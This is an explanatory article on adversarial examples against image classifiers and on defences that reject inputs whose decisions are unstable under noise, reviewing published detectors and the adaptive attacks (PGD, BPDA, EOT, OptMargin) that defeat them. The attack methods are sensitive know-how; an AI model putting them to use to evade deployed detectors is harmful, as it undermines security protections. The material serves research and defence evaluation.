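# Detecting adversarial examples by how unstable the classifier's decision is, and how to evaluate defences that reject inputs

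## What are adversarial examples, and what does a rejecting classifier do about them?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a well-known example, in which a change too faint for a person to see switches a classifier's label for a photograph from "panda" to "gibbon". Researchers have tried to train classifiers that give the right answer anyway. They have also tried to build classifiers that reject suspicious inputs, such as those for which the decision changes too easily when the input or the network itself is slightly disturbed.

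### Classifiers and small changes

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. For a neural network that classifies images, x is a list of pixel values. The network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the label is the class with the highest probability. If the logits for cat, dog and ship are 4.1, 3.8 and −2.0, the label is "cat", with "dog" close behind. Every possible image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. A decision boundary is the set of points where two classes tie for the highest score, and moving an image across the boundary changes its label.

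The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They picked an image and a wrong label, then searched for the smallest change that would make the network return that label. For every network and every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. In one set of pictures that the network had labelled correctly, such changes made it label every picture "ostrich". Random noise did far less harm. On handwritten digits, noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while tailored changes with a spread some sixteen times smaller left none. The definition has changed little since then. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that hides a small,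 well-crafted change.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes are enough, starting with the simplest model, in which a class score is just a weighted sum of n pixel values. If each value moves by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. The rise therefore grows with the number of values, even though none of them moves by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work on them. Tanay and Griffin object that the ordinary score of an untampered image also grows with n, as *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) reports. Nothing below depends on who is right.

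### The perturbation budget

With no limit on the changes, an attacker could replace the panda with a picture of a gibbon. A claim of robustness therefore has to state a perturbation budget ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make, and the norm used to measure it. A norm is a rule for expressing the size of a change as one number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

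CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. Image files typically store each number as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1 and one step of brightness is 1/255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each of the 3,072 numbers by up to eight steps. For example, a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. A value of 3 can fall only to 0, because the result must still be a valid image.

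An ℓ2 budget instead limits the total change. The defence paper *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) uses 8/255 for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for ℓ2 attacks. An attacker can spread an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 evenly over the picture, changing each number by little more than two steps, or use it all on a single number, changing that one by half its range. Robustness under one norm therefore does not guarantee robustness under the other.

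### How an attack finds its example

An untargeted attack looks for any wrong label, while a targeted attack looks for a particular wrong label chosen beforehand. Targeted attacks are harder to carry out, but their success is often more informative, because an untargeted attack may only confuse two similar classes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) remark in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that confusing a German shepherd with a Doberman may mean very little. Untargeted attacks are harder to defend against, because the defender must rule out every wrong label.

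Both kinds of attack usually rely on the machinery that trains the network. Training uses a loss L(x, y), a number that is large when the network does badly on input x with true label y, and lowers it by adjusting the network's weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the image. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, tells the attacker how the loss responds to a small increase in each pixel value. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step of size ε along the signs of the gradient. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, one step is:

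xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) ]

Here xₜ is the altered image after t steps, and the starting image x₀ is usually a random point within the budget around the original image. The attacker recomputes the gradient at xₜ at each step. The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction for each pixel value, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by exactly the step size α. The projection Π then brings any value outside the budget back to the edge, and in practice the attacker also clips the values to the valid range. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the target label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, to lower the loss on the target.

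On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples to make it more robust, allowing each value to change by at most eight brightness levels, with α = 2 and seven repetitions. If the gradient keeps pushing a value of 120 upwards, it goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128, and then stays there because the projection returns 130 to 128. The trained network classified 87.3% of untampered test images correctly. The same network's accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on true robustness, and a weaker attack gives a looser bound.

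PGD needs a usable gradient, and many defences do not supply one. Two techniques repair this.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) is a way to attack defences that use randomness, such as rotating the image at random or adding noise before classifying it. The attacker samples many random choices, computes the gradient for each and follows the average, which leads to an input that fools the classifier for most of them. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues devised the method for physical objects in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) and used it to 3D-print a turtle that a standard classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs.

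Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with steps that have no useful gradient, such as rounding pixel values. The attacker runs the defence unchanged to get its output, but replaces the step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the step's output is close to its input, the approximation can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced BPDA in 2018. With BPDA, EOT and a third technique, they completely overcame six of nine defences that were recent at the time, and partly overcame a seventh.

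### Adding the option to refuse

A rejecting classifier consists of a classifier f and a rejection rule r. If r accepts an input x, the system returns the label f(x). Otherwise it returns no label and has to respond in some other way. Metzen and colleagues had in mind semi-autonomous machines that switch off their autonomy and call for a human. Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017), in *When Not to Classify*, add the examples of a car that pulls over and a hospital that takes a new scan instead of diagnosing from a doctored one. They also point out that a correct label helps no honest user if the attacker supplied the image and is the only one who will read the answer.

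The option to refuse changes what the attacker must achieve. Starting from an image x with true label y, the attacker needs an input x′ that meets three conditions together:

- the change is within the budget, ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε;
- the classifier gets it wrong, f(x′) ≠ y;
- the rejection rule accepts it, r(x′) = accept.

An x′ within the budget is a successful evasion only if r accepts it and f mislabels it. If r rejects x′, the attacker fails even if x′ fools f. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) defines a system as robust on x if it accepts the untampered x and labels it correctly, and if no successful evasion exists within the budget. Without the requirement that the system accept the untampered x, a system that rejected every input would count as perfectly robust.

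Most rejection rules compute a number from the input and compare it with a threshold, τ. In a defence based on instability, the number is an instability statistic, s(x), which measures how easily the decision on x changes under small perturbations. The rule refuses x when s(x) is above τ. Its false positive rate is the share of untampered inputs it refuses, and its detection rate is the share of adversarial examples it refuses. In an invented example, a tester runs the rule on 1,000 untampered images and 1,000 adversarial examples. At τ = 0.5 it refuses 10 of the untampered images and 600 of the adversarial examples, so the false positive rate is 1% and the detection rate is 60%. Lowering τ to 0.3 may raise the detection rate to 90% but also raise the false positive rate to 10%. Because the threshold affects both rates, neither means much without the other. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial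 Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, recommend reporting at least the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%. Fuller ways of scoring build on these two rates.

### Who is attacking?

The detection rate in that illustration depends on which attack produced the 1,000 adversarial examples. An unaware attack targets the classifier f and ignores the rejection rule. An attacker designs an adaptive attack for a particular defence, with full knowledge of how it works. (Carlini and Wagner speak of "zero-knowledge" and "perfect-knowledge" adversaries, and Metzen and colleagues of static and dynamic ones.) If the defence draws random numbers when it runs, even this attacker knows only their distribution, not the values drawn.

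A security claim has to hold against adaptive attacks. An unaware attack stops as soon as f is wrong, and it is not designed to avoid leaving detectable marks on the image. A high detection rate shows that the rule recognises those marks, but other images within the same budget might fool f without them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also stress that a defender has to show that no attack can work, because one working attack is enough to break a defence.

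Keeping a detector secret protects less than one would hope. Metzen and colleagues observe that a classifier's output often has to be shown to users, whereas a detector's can stay inside the system, so one might argue that assuming full knowledge is too generous to the attacker. Carlini and Wagner tested the value of this secrecy by training two detectors of Metzen's design on separate halves of a data set of handwritten digits and giving the attacker the classifier but only one of the detectors. Examples made against that detector also got past the hidden one 84% of the time, and 98% if the attacker accepted a somewhat larger change.

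### Ten detectors in 2017

Refusing tampered inputs looked easier than classifying them correctly, and by Tramèr's definition it is no harder. A classifier that labels every input within the budget correctly already meets that definition without refusing anything. A rejecting classifier may meet it without knowing the right label for any tampered image, as long as it detects the tampering. There was also encouraging evidence that detection could work, as small networks trained to tell tampered images from genuine ones did so with an accuracy that surprised their designers, given that people could see no difference.

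Carlini and Wagner tested ten such detection methods from seven papers. They used their own attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that fools the classifier instead of keeping within a fixed limit. A detector can therefore be judged by how much larger a change the attacker needs once it is in place. Even when the attack did not take the detectors into account, six of the ten did markedly worse than their designers had believed. Versions adapted to the detectors got past all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped appreciably only on simple data.

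Metzen's detector caught 99% of examples from older, simpler attacks. Against the stronger attack, which was also not designed to evade the detector, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, with a false positive rate of 28%. An adaptive attack then defeated it with changes that were still invisible, though about a third larger than those needed to fool the classifier alone. A different method, which looked for unusual statistical components in the image, worked on handwritten digits because the border pixels of those images are nearly always exactly zero and the attacks had changed them. On CIFAR-10, where the borders are not blank, the difference between adversarial and ordinary images disappeared.

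The detector that held out best measured instability. Feinman and colleagues had proposed running the network repeatedly with dropout, which switches off a random part of it each time, and rejecting the input if the outputs varied too much. This caught 95% of attacks on CIFAR-10 that were not designed to evade it. It also detected 60% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack, because gradient descent could not optimise the objective they had chosen. They then averaged the attack's loss over many random versions of the network, much as EOT does, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the change they needed was about five times larger than without the defence, though still imperceptible. They called the detector the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken", and thought randomisation was the most promising direction for further work.

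## Why might a tampered image have an unstable decision, and how is instability measured?

Feinman and colleagues disturbed the network and measured how much its outputs varied. Most later tests disturb the image instead. Many attacks look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, so they stop just across the decision boundary. An untampered image usually lies further from any boundary. A little random noise should therefore often change the label of a tampered image but rarely that of an untampered one.

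### The chance that noise flips a label

We can calculate the size of the effect for a linear classifier with two classes. Given an image x, the classifier computes w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant, and returns one class if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. The boundary is the flat surface where the result is zero, and its Euclidean distance from x is d = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

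Now add Gaussian noise η to the image, drawing a separate random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ for each pixel value. Let u be the direction of length one that points from x straight at the boundary. Only the part of the noise along u, which is t = u·η, can change the label. A weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers is itself Gaussian, and because u has length one, t has mean 0 and standard deviation σ however many pixels the image has. The label changes exactly when t exceeds d, so

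P(flip) = P(t > d) = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z.

| Distance from the boundary | Chance that one noisy copy changes label | Chance that at least one of 50 copies does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2σ | 42% | almost 100% |
| 3σ | 0.13% | 6.5% |
| 4σ | 0.003% | 0.16% |

Suppose an attack stops 0.2σ past the boundary. Of 50 noisy copies of the adversarial image, about 21 return to the original class. An untampered image 3σ from the boundary will usually produce no class changes in 50 copies, so counting the changes separates the two. But an adversarial example 4σ past the boundary would appear more stable than that untampered image. The count measures distance from the boundary, so it reveals tampering only when the attack has left the image close to the boundary.

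### Why noise misses what an attack finds

The same calculation shows why a classifier can withstand heavy noise but be fooled by a tiny attack. The squared length of the noise on a CIFAR-10 image is the sum of 3,072 squared numbers that average σ² each, so its length is about √3072 · σ, or 55σ. But the noise moves the image only about σ towards or away from the boundary. The rest is spread over the other 3,071 directions, which run parallel to the boundary and don't affect the label. An attacker can move the image straight towards the boundary, so a change barely longer than d is enough. Random noise has to be about 55 times as long before it typically moves the image that far in the same direction.

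Stability to random noise therefore does not imply stability to chosen perturbations. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, give each kind of stability its own definition. A classifier is stable at x within radius R if no change of length up to R alters the label. It is stable with confidence υ if a change drawn at random from a stated distribution within that radius leaves the label alone with probability at least υ. They prove that, near a flat boundary, a change drawn uniformly from a ball of radius R around an image with n pixel values satisfies

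P(flip) ≤ ½ · (1 − d²/R²)^(n/2).

For n = 3,072 and random changes up to five times as long as the distance to the boundary, the bound is below 10⁻²⁷.

Real networks show the same gap, though a smaller one. Sutton and colleagues trained a separate small network for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes and attacked each image along its gradient, recording the shortest change that altered the label. In the median case, the attack succeeded on 90% of the test images that the network had classified correctly. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of these vulnerable images. When the random changes were up to twice as long as the attack's, at least one altered the label for only 0.17% of the images. The share rose to 2.6% with changes up to five times as long, and to 41% with changes up to ten times as long. They also tested two standard networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000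 classes, with each photograph represented by 150,528 numbers. The attack fooled these networks on 94% and 97% of images, while random changes ten times as long altered the label for only 2.5% and 1.4% of the vulnerable ones. On CIFAR-10, training on noisy images lowered accuracy considerably and hardly reduced the attack's success.

If the boundary were flat, the figure would be at most about 0.02% of images, rather than 41%. The gap may be partly because the attack searched in only one direction, so the change it found is an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. If the true distance were half that, the flat-boundary calculation would predict at least one flip for nearly every image.

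For the tests described below, detecting attacks with random noise is less inefficient than Sutton and colleagues conclude. They argue that the number of samples needed to see a single flip grows exponentially with n, but this happens when the total length of the noise stays fixed as images get larger. If the noise per pixel stays fixed instead, the total length grows with √n, and the bound approaches ½ · exp(−d²/2σ²), which does not contain n. Sutton and colleagues caution that perturbations of a fixed size per pixel need separate treatment. They also study a model in which the two classes touch, and there the chance of a random flip stays above zero however many dimensions the data have. An image that an attack has left right at the boundary is in much the same position. Their conclusion does apply to an adversarial example well inside the wrong class.

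### The recovery window

Some defences reject nothing, and instead add noise to the input or compress it, then return the label of the altered image. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) compared five such alterations in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*: Gaussian noise, uniform noise, a reduction in the number of colours and two kinds of compression. They attacked ordinary networks with PGD and with Carlini and Wagner's attack, both tuned to change the image as little as possible, and accuracy fell to zero. Each alteration then restored the correct label for many of the images. At the best setting, accuracy returned to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet, against 93.6% and 76.1% on untampered images. The five alterations performed similarly, and accuracy depended far more on the strength of the alteration than on its type.

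Dziedzic and Krishnan use the term "recovery window" for the range of noise strengths that overwhelm the attacker's change but still let the classifier recognise the picture. An attacker can eliminate this window by moving the image further into the wrong class, because any noise strong enough to return it to the correct class then also ruins the classifier's accuracy. Dziedzic and Krishnan report that the attacker's larger changes remain imperceptible.

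The attacker does not need to know which alteration the defender uses. In one experiment, the attacker assumed a single kind of noise, drawn from a Laplace distribution, and adapted to it in a single step. These images cut the accuracy of the five other defences on CIFAR-10 to between 3% and 39%. With unlimited adaptive steps, accuracy fell to zero.

Dziedzic and Krishnan also measured the second derivatives of a network's output, which describe how sharply its response bends around an image. The largest of these were on average about ten times as high around adversarial examples as around the original images. For untampered images, the class with the highest confidence was always the one whose score had the smallest gradient. This was often not true of adversarial examples, and the mismatch was more common the smaller the attacker's change was. They conclude that the instability arises from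 the way attacks optimise their examples.

A curved decision boundary can add to the instability. *Persistent Classification* (Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues, 2024) measures stability by the largest noise level σ up to which at least 70% of noisy copies keep their label, called the 0.7-persistence. For a flat boundary, this is about 1.9 times the distance d to the boundary, so two points equally far from it on opposite sides would have the same persistence. Bell and colleagues followed a straight line from a photograph of a goldfinch to an adversarial version of it, and found that persistence dropped abruptly where the label changed. They take this as a sign that the boundary curves so that the original class fills more of the space around it. If so, the tampered image sits in a narrow pocket, and noise can carry it out in many directions. Over many goldfinch photographs, the average persistence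 on one ImageNet network was 0.0146 for the originals and 0.0011 for the adversarial versions, and on another it was 0.0155 and 0.0049.

### Measuring the response to random noise

A rejection rule can treat a flipped label as a warning, but a label carries little information. The probability behind it may fall a long way before the label changes. Huang, Wang and Wang, in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Detection by Random Perturbations* (2019), therefore measure the relative loss of probability,

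r = [F_c(x) − F_c(x + η)] / F_c(x),

where c is the class that the classifier chose for x and F_c is the probability it gives to that class. If noise lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.20, r is 0.75.

The test computes r for m noisy copies of the input. The instability statistic consists of 17 quantiles of these values, from the 10th percentile to the 90th. A support vector machine, a standard method for learning to separate two groups, turns the quantiles into one score, and the test rejects inputs whose score exceeds a threshold. The support vector machine has to learn from both clean and adversarial examples, so the defender must choose an attack to generate the adversarial ones. With m = 50, checking an input takes 51 runs of the classifier. The test uses only the classifier's output probabilities, so it doesn't need gradients or access to the network's interior.

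To choose σ, Huang and colleagues use the flip probability derived above. If one noisy copy crosses the boundary with probability p, at least one of m copies crosses with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. Setting p = 1/m makes this at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%. For m = 50, p is 2%, which corresponds to a distance of 2.05σ. They also assume the worst case, in which the original image lay on the boundary, so the attacker's whole change counts as distance past it. With σ = 0.05 on CIFAR-10, the test should then work for changes of length up to about 0.10. In their experiment, detection held up to about that length and declined steadily beyond it.

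However, the length of the change doesn't reliably predict how often the test catches examples from different attacks. At a false positive rate of 5%, the test caught 98.7% of examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack, whose changes had a length of 0.29, but only 77.2% of examples made with a single gradient step of length 0.05. Detection should depend on how far the image is past the decision boundary, and Carlini and Wagner's attack in its usual form stops soon after crossing it, no matter how far away the boundary was.

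Both detection rates also depend on retraining the classifier on noisy images, which Huang and colleagues did so that untampered inputs would keep their labels under noise. The retraining lowered ordinary accuracy by 1 to 3%. Without it, the detection rate for Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10 was 77.1%.

Huang and colleagues tried several adaptive attacks of their own. In one, they adjusted Carlini and Wagner's attack until the classifier gave the wrong class an average probability of 0.97, up from 0.73. For a detector trained on a different attack, the detection rate fell by about 12 percentage points to 83.7%. Another attack added the detector's score to the attacker's objective. Because the noise and the quantiles block ordinary gradients, they estimated the gradient numerically, one pixel at a time. They did this only on handwritten digits, where the detector still caught 95.6%.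 But they found that the detector's loss fluctuated from run to run even when the image did not change, and these fluctuations swamped the gradient estimate. The 95.6% is therefore weak evidence of how the detector would perform against an attacker with a better way of finding gradients.

### Attacking the input again

An attack searches for the shortest path to the decision boundary, which random noise seldom follows. In *Attack as Defense* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the defender attacks every incoming image and counts the steps until its label changes. A low count is a sign that the boundary is close.

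Zhao and colleagues first checked the premise with CLEVER, an existing method that estimates the smallest change needed to alter an image's label. The average estimate was 0.385 for 100 untampered CIFAR-10 images, but 0.0005, about 770 times smaller, for versions made with Carlini and Wagner's attack. For versions made with the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues it was 0.274, much closer to the untampered average, because that attack moves a fixed distance and does not stop at the decision boundary. CLEVER was too slow to run on every input, taking up to 1,150 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one graphics card. Counting attack steps is a faster substitute.

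They propose two threshold rules. The first compares an input's count with the counts of 1,000 untampered images and 1,000 adversarial examples, and rejects the input if most of the 100 nearest counts belong to adversarial examples. The second needs only untampered images. It rejects an input whose count is more than 1.28 standard deviations below their mean count, which gives a false positive rate of 10%. The defender can also run the test with four different attacks and accept an input if at least two of the tests accept it.

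The amount of computation depends on both the input and the attack. Zhao and colleagues obtained their best results on CIFAR-10 with the basic iterative method (BIM), which works like PGD but starts from the image instead of a random point. BIM queried the classifier 14 times on average for an adversarial example and 65 times for an untampered image. On ImageNet, it needed one query for an adversarial example and four for an untampered image. Each step also requires a gradient, which takes more computation than classifying the image. An attack that uses only the classifier's labels avoids gradients, but it took 252 queries for an adversarial CIFAR-10 image and 744 for an untampered one.

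Both groups summarise their results with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen adversarial example as more suspicious than a randomly chosen untampered image. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table gives results for the noise test without retraining and for the step count with BIM. DeepFool is an attack that repeatedly steps towards the nearest boundary. The two groups used different networks and attack settings, so the table can't be used to rank the tests.

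| Test and data | Single step | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, handwritten digits | – | 0.986 | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| Huang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | – | 0.928 | 0.984 | 0.957 |
| Huang and colleagues, ImageNet | – | 0.919 | 0.910 | 0.869 |
| Zhao and colleagues, handwritten digits | 0.992 | 1.000 | – | 1.000 |
| Zhao and colleagues, CIFAR-10, weaker network | 0.712 | 0.864 | – | 0.998 |
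| Zhao and colleagues, CIFAR-10, stronger network | 0.899 | – | 0.990 | 0.918 |
| Zhao and colleagues, ImageNet | 0.976 | – | 0.979 | 0.973 |

The lowest value is for the single-step attack on a CIFAR-10 network with an ordinary accuracy of only 80.3%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the network, since many of its untampered images were also easy to attack. A test with a high AUC can still reject many untampered images at a given threshold. When they matched the false positive rate of a rival method on CIFAR-10, the BIM test caught 93.0% of adversarial examples but rejected up to 26% of untampered images. Carlini and Wagner recommended a false positive rate of 1%.

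Zhao and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the test. They thought it infeasible to optimise the step count directly, because it has no gradient and computing it once requires running a whole attack. Instead they raised the margin by which the wrong class must lead in Carlini and Wagner's attack. On CIFAR-10, raising this margin from 0 to 8 increased the steps needed to attack the image again from 1.4 to 34, while the length of the attacker's change grew only from 0.41 to 0.99.

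They believed the larger change makes the attack easier to detect, so they combined the step count with other defences. On handwritten digits, the step count alone missed about 3% of adversarial examples at a margin of 20, and a second detector for large changes caught those. On CIFAR-10, they combined it with a network trained on adversarial examples, and at most 3% of attacks succeeded. The attacker in these trials varied only the margin and did not search for images that would pass both defences.

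### What every instability test takes for granted

Each of these tests is secure only if every misclassified image x′ within the perturbation budget has an instability statistic above the threshold. Feature squeezing, region-based classification and the log-odds test also check how the output responds to small disturbances, and they depend on the same assumption. The two-sided test of Hu, Yu and colleagues does too, except that it also counts unusual stability as suspicious.

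Even a standard attack can produce adversarial images that are more stable than the originals. Bell and colleagues attacked a range of networks trained on handwritten digits. The adversarial images were less stable on the larger networks, as expected, but more stable on the simplest ones, which had a single layer. On one of these, the average persistence was 1.92 for untampered images and 12.22 for adversarial ones. Fooling such a network took a large change, and the altered image often lay deep inside the wrong class.

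An attacker can also aim for this outcome. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image lies 0.3 from a flat boundary and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An attack that minimises the change stops just past 0.3, and a noise test with σ = 0.05 easily detects the result. If the attacker instead uses the whole budget in the same direction, the image ends up 0.2 past the boundary, which is 4σ. A noisy copy then changes label with a probability of 0.003%, so 50 copies will almost certainly show no change. The boundaries of real networks curve, so the extra distance may add less stability than this, and measuring how much it adds requires an attack that searches for stable wrong answers.

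## Does a noise test hold up against an attacker who knows about it?

Attacks that search for stable wrong answers have defeated three well-known defences that check how a classifier responds to small disturbances. All three had done well against attacks not designed to evade them. Their designers had also tested two of them against adaptive attacks, but stronger adaptive attacks soon followed.

### Feature squeezing

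An image contains more detail than a classifier needs, and the extra detail gives an attacker room to make changes. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, therefore simplify the image in two ways and check whether the classifier's output stays the same. Reducing the colour depth to b bits rounds each pixel value to one of 2ᵇ evenly spaced levels, which removes small changes spread over many pixels. A median filter replaces each pixel value with the median of the values around it, which removes large changes to a few pixels.

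The detector runs the classifier on the original image, the version with fewer colours and the smoothed version. Each run produces a list of class probabilities. The distance between two lists is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, and the instability statistic is the largest distance between any two of the three lists. For example, if the classifier gives "ship" 0.9 and "truck" 0.1 on the original, then 0.2 and 0.8 on the smoothed version, the distance is 1.4. The detector rejects the image if the statistic is above a threshold.

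Xu and colleagues claimed only that their detector works against attackers who don't know about it. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that it detected Carlini and Wagner's attacks with 98.80% accuracy on handwritten digits and 87.50% on CIFAR-10.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, built an adaptive attack on the detector. It searches for a small change that makes the classifier mislabel the image both before and after smoothing. Gradients pass through a median filter, so the attacker can treat the filter as part of the network. Colour rounding blocks gradients, so they left the colour-rounded image out of the gradient calculation but included it when they computed the detector's statistic. They kept an altered image only if the classifier got it wrong and the statistic was below 0.3076, the threshold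 that worked best for Xu and colleagues on handwritten digits. The attack repeats the search from several random starting points and keeps the smallest change.

The attack succeeded on every image tested. On CIFAR-10, the average change had an ℓ2 length of 0.601, compared with 0.214 without the defence. A change of 0.601 spread evenly over the picture alters each value by less than three brightness steps. The average statistic was 0.168 for the adversarial images and 0.225 for the originals, so the adversarial images were more stable by the detector's own measure. On handwritten digits, the length rose from 1.38 to 4.76. A change of 4.76 is equivalent to turning about 23 of the 784 pixels from black to white, though He, Wei and colleagues call it very small.

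Feature squeezing thus roughly tripled the change the attacker needed. Smoothing contributed little. Separate attacks on each component on CIFAR-10 needed changes averaging 0.945 in length for colour reduction and 0.205 for smoothing, the latter no more than for the undefended network. An attacker may not need to model the components. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that standard attacks with stronger settings get past the combined detector with little visible change to the image.

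### Voting over a region

*Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* (Cao and Gong, 2017) uses instability to correct the label instead of rejecting the input. Its defence draws 1,000 random points from a small cube around the image, runs the classifier on each and returns the most common label. If an adversarial example has only just crossed the boundary, most of the cube should still lie in the original class.

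A large cube around an untampered image also reaches into wrong classes, so Cao and Gong chose the largest cube that did not lower accuracy on a separate set of untampered images. On CIFAR-10, this let each pixel value vary by about five brightness steps in either direction. Accuracy on untampered test images stayed at 90.1%, while the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's targeted ℓ2 attack dropped from 100% to 2.6%.

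Cao and Gong also report an attack that gets around the vote. They ran Carlini and Wagner's attack with several settings for how far the wrong class must lead, and kept the smallest change that fooled the vote. The attack again succeeded every time. On CIFAR-10, the average length of the change rose only from 0.18 to 0.26, which is about one brightness step per pixel value. Cao and Gong argue that large margins make some handwritten digits hard for people to recognise, so those cases should not count as successes. That is fair for the digits, but it hardly applies to such small changes on CIFAR-10.

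They also tried an adaptive attack that takes an adversarial example and enlarges its change in the same direction. When the change was doubled, at most 64% of these attacks succeeded on handwritten digits. But the direction that reaches the decision boundary soonest may not lead to the most stable wrong answer.

He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, search for stability directly. Their attack, OptMargin, stands in for the vote with 20 copies of the image. One copy is unaltered, and each of the other 19 has a fixed disturbance vᵢ added to it. The disturbances all have the same length and point in random directions at right angles to one another. The attack minimises

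‖x′ − x‖² + c · (ℓ₁ + … + ℓ₂₀),

where ℓᵢ is the amount by which the true class still leads on copy i, or zero if the classifier already gets that copy wrong. The constant c sets the balance between a small change and success on all 20 copies. Random points in the cube tend to fall between the disturbed copies, so the classifier usually gets them wrong too.

He, Li and Song tested the attack on 100 images from each data set, against a vote over 100 points:

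| Images | Accuracy of the vote, handwritten digits | Accuracy of the vote, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Untampered | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary minimal-change attack | 95% | 71% |
| OptMargin | 1% | 5% |

On CIFAR-10, the root-mean-square change per pixel value was 1.13 brightness steps, compared with 0.82 for the ordinary attack. On handwritten digits, the change roughly doubled and became visible, though the original digit was still clear.

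OptMargin examples were still less stable than untampered images. He, Li and Song measured the distance to the decision boundary in many random directions, and trained a second classifier to recognise adversarial images from these distances. It distinguished OptMargin examples from untampered images with 90.4% accuracy. However, OptMargin was not designed to evade this second classifier, and He, Li and Song leave open whether a better attack could imitate the decision boundary around an untampered image.

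### The log-odds test

A misclassified input can keep its wrong label under noise while its logits change in an unusual way. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) introduces a test for such changes.

Let z_k(x) be the logit for class k, and let c be the class that the classifier chooses for x. The lead of c over another class k is

L_k(x) = z_c(x) − z_k(x).

Because of the way softmax works, this difference equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, hence the name "log-odds". The test adds random noise η many times and computes how much of the lead disappears on average:

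D_k(x) = L_k(x) − E[L_k(x + η)].

Suppose an attacker has altered a photograph of a dog so that the classifier labels it "cat", and "cat" leads "dog" by 8. Under noise, the average lead drops to 3, so D is 5 for "dog". The label is still "cat", but the noise has undone part of the attack. Roth and colleagues expect noise to change the lead much less on an unaltered image, and in no particular direction.

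Noise affects some pairs of classes more than others, so a single threshold would be too strict for one pair and too lenient for another. Roth and colleagues therefore compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the loss of lead separately for each pair, using untampered training images. The test rejects x if, for any class k other than c,

(D_k(x) − μ_ck) / σ_ck ≥ τ_ck.

If the lead of "cat" over "dog" falls by 1 on average for untampered cats, with a standard deviation of 1, the altered dog scores (5 − 1)/1 = 4. With ten classes there are 90 thresholds τ_ck, because "cat" over "dog" and "dog" over "cat" are different pairs. Roth and colleagues set the thresholds to detect as many adversarial examples as possible while keeping the false positive rate below 1%. The full test uses several kinds and strengths of noise, with 256 noisy copies for each, and takes a majority vote.

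The test can only detect tampering through the way a real network's response curves around the image, not through the image's distance from the boundary. In a linear classifier, noise with an average of zero raises the lead as much as it lowers it, so D is zero wherever the image lies. Roth and colleagues also measured distance directly and found that their adversarial examples were on average further from the nearest boundary than the untampered images (0.37 against 0.27). These examples came from PGD, which does not stop at the boundary. Noise raised the probability of the original class faster than that of any other, but never enough to make it the highest, so a test that counts changed labels would have missed many of these examples.

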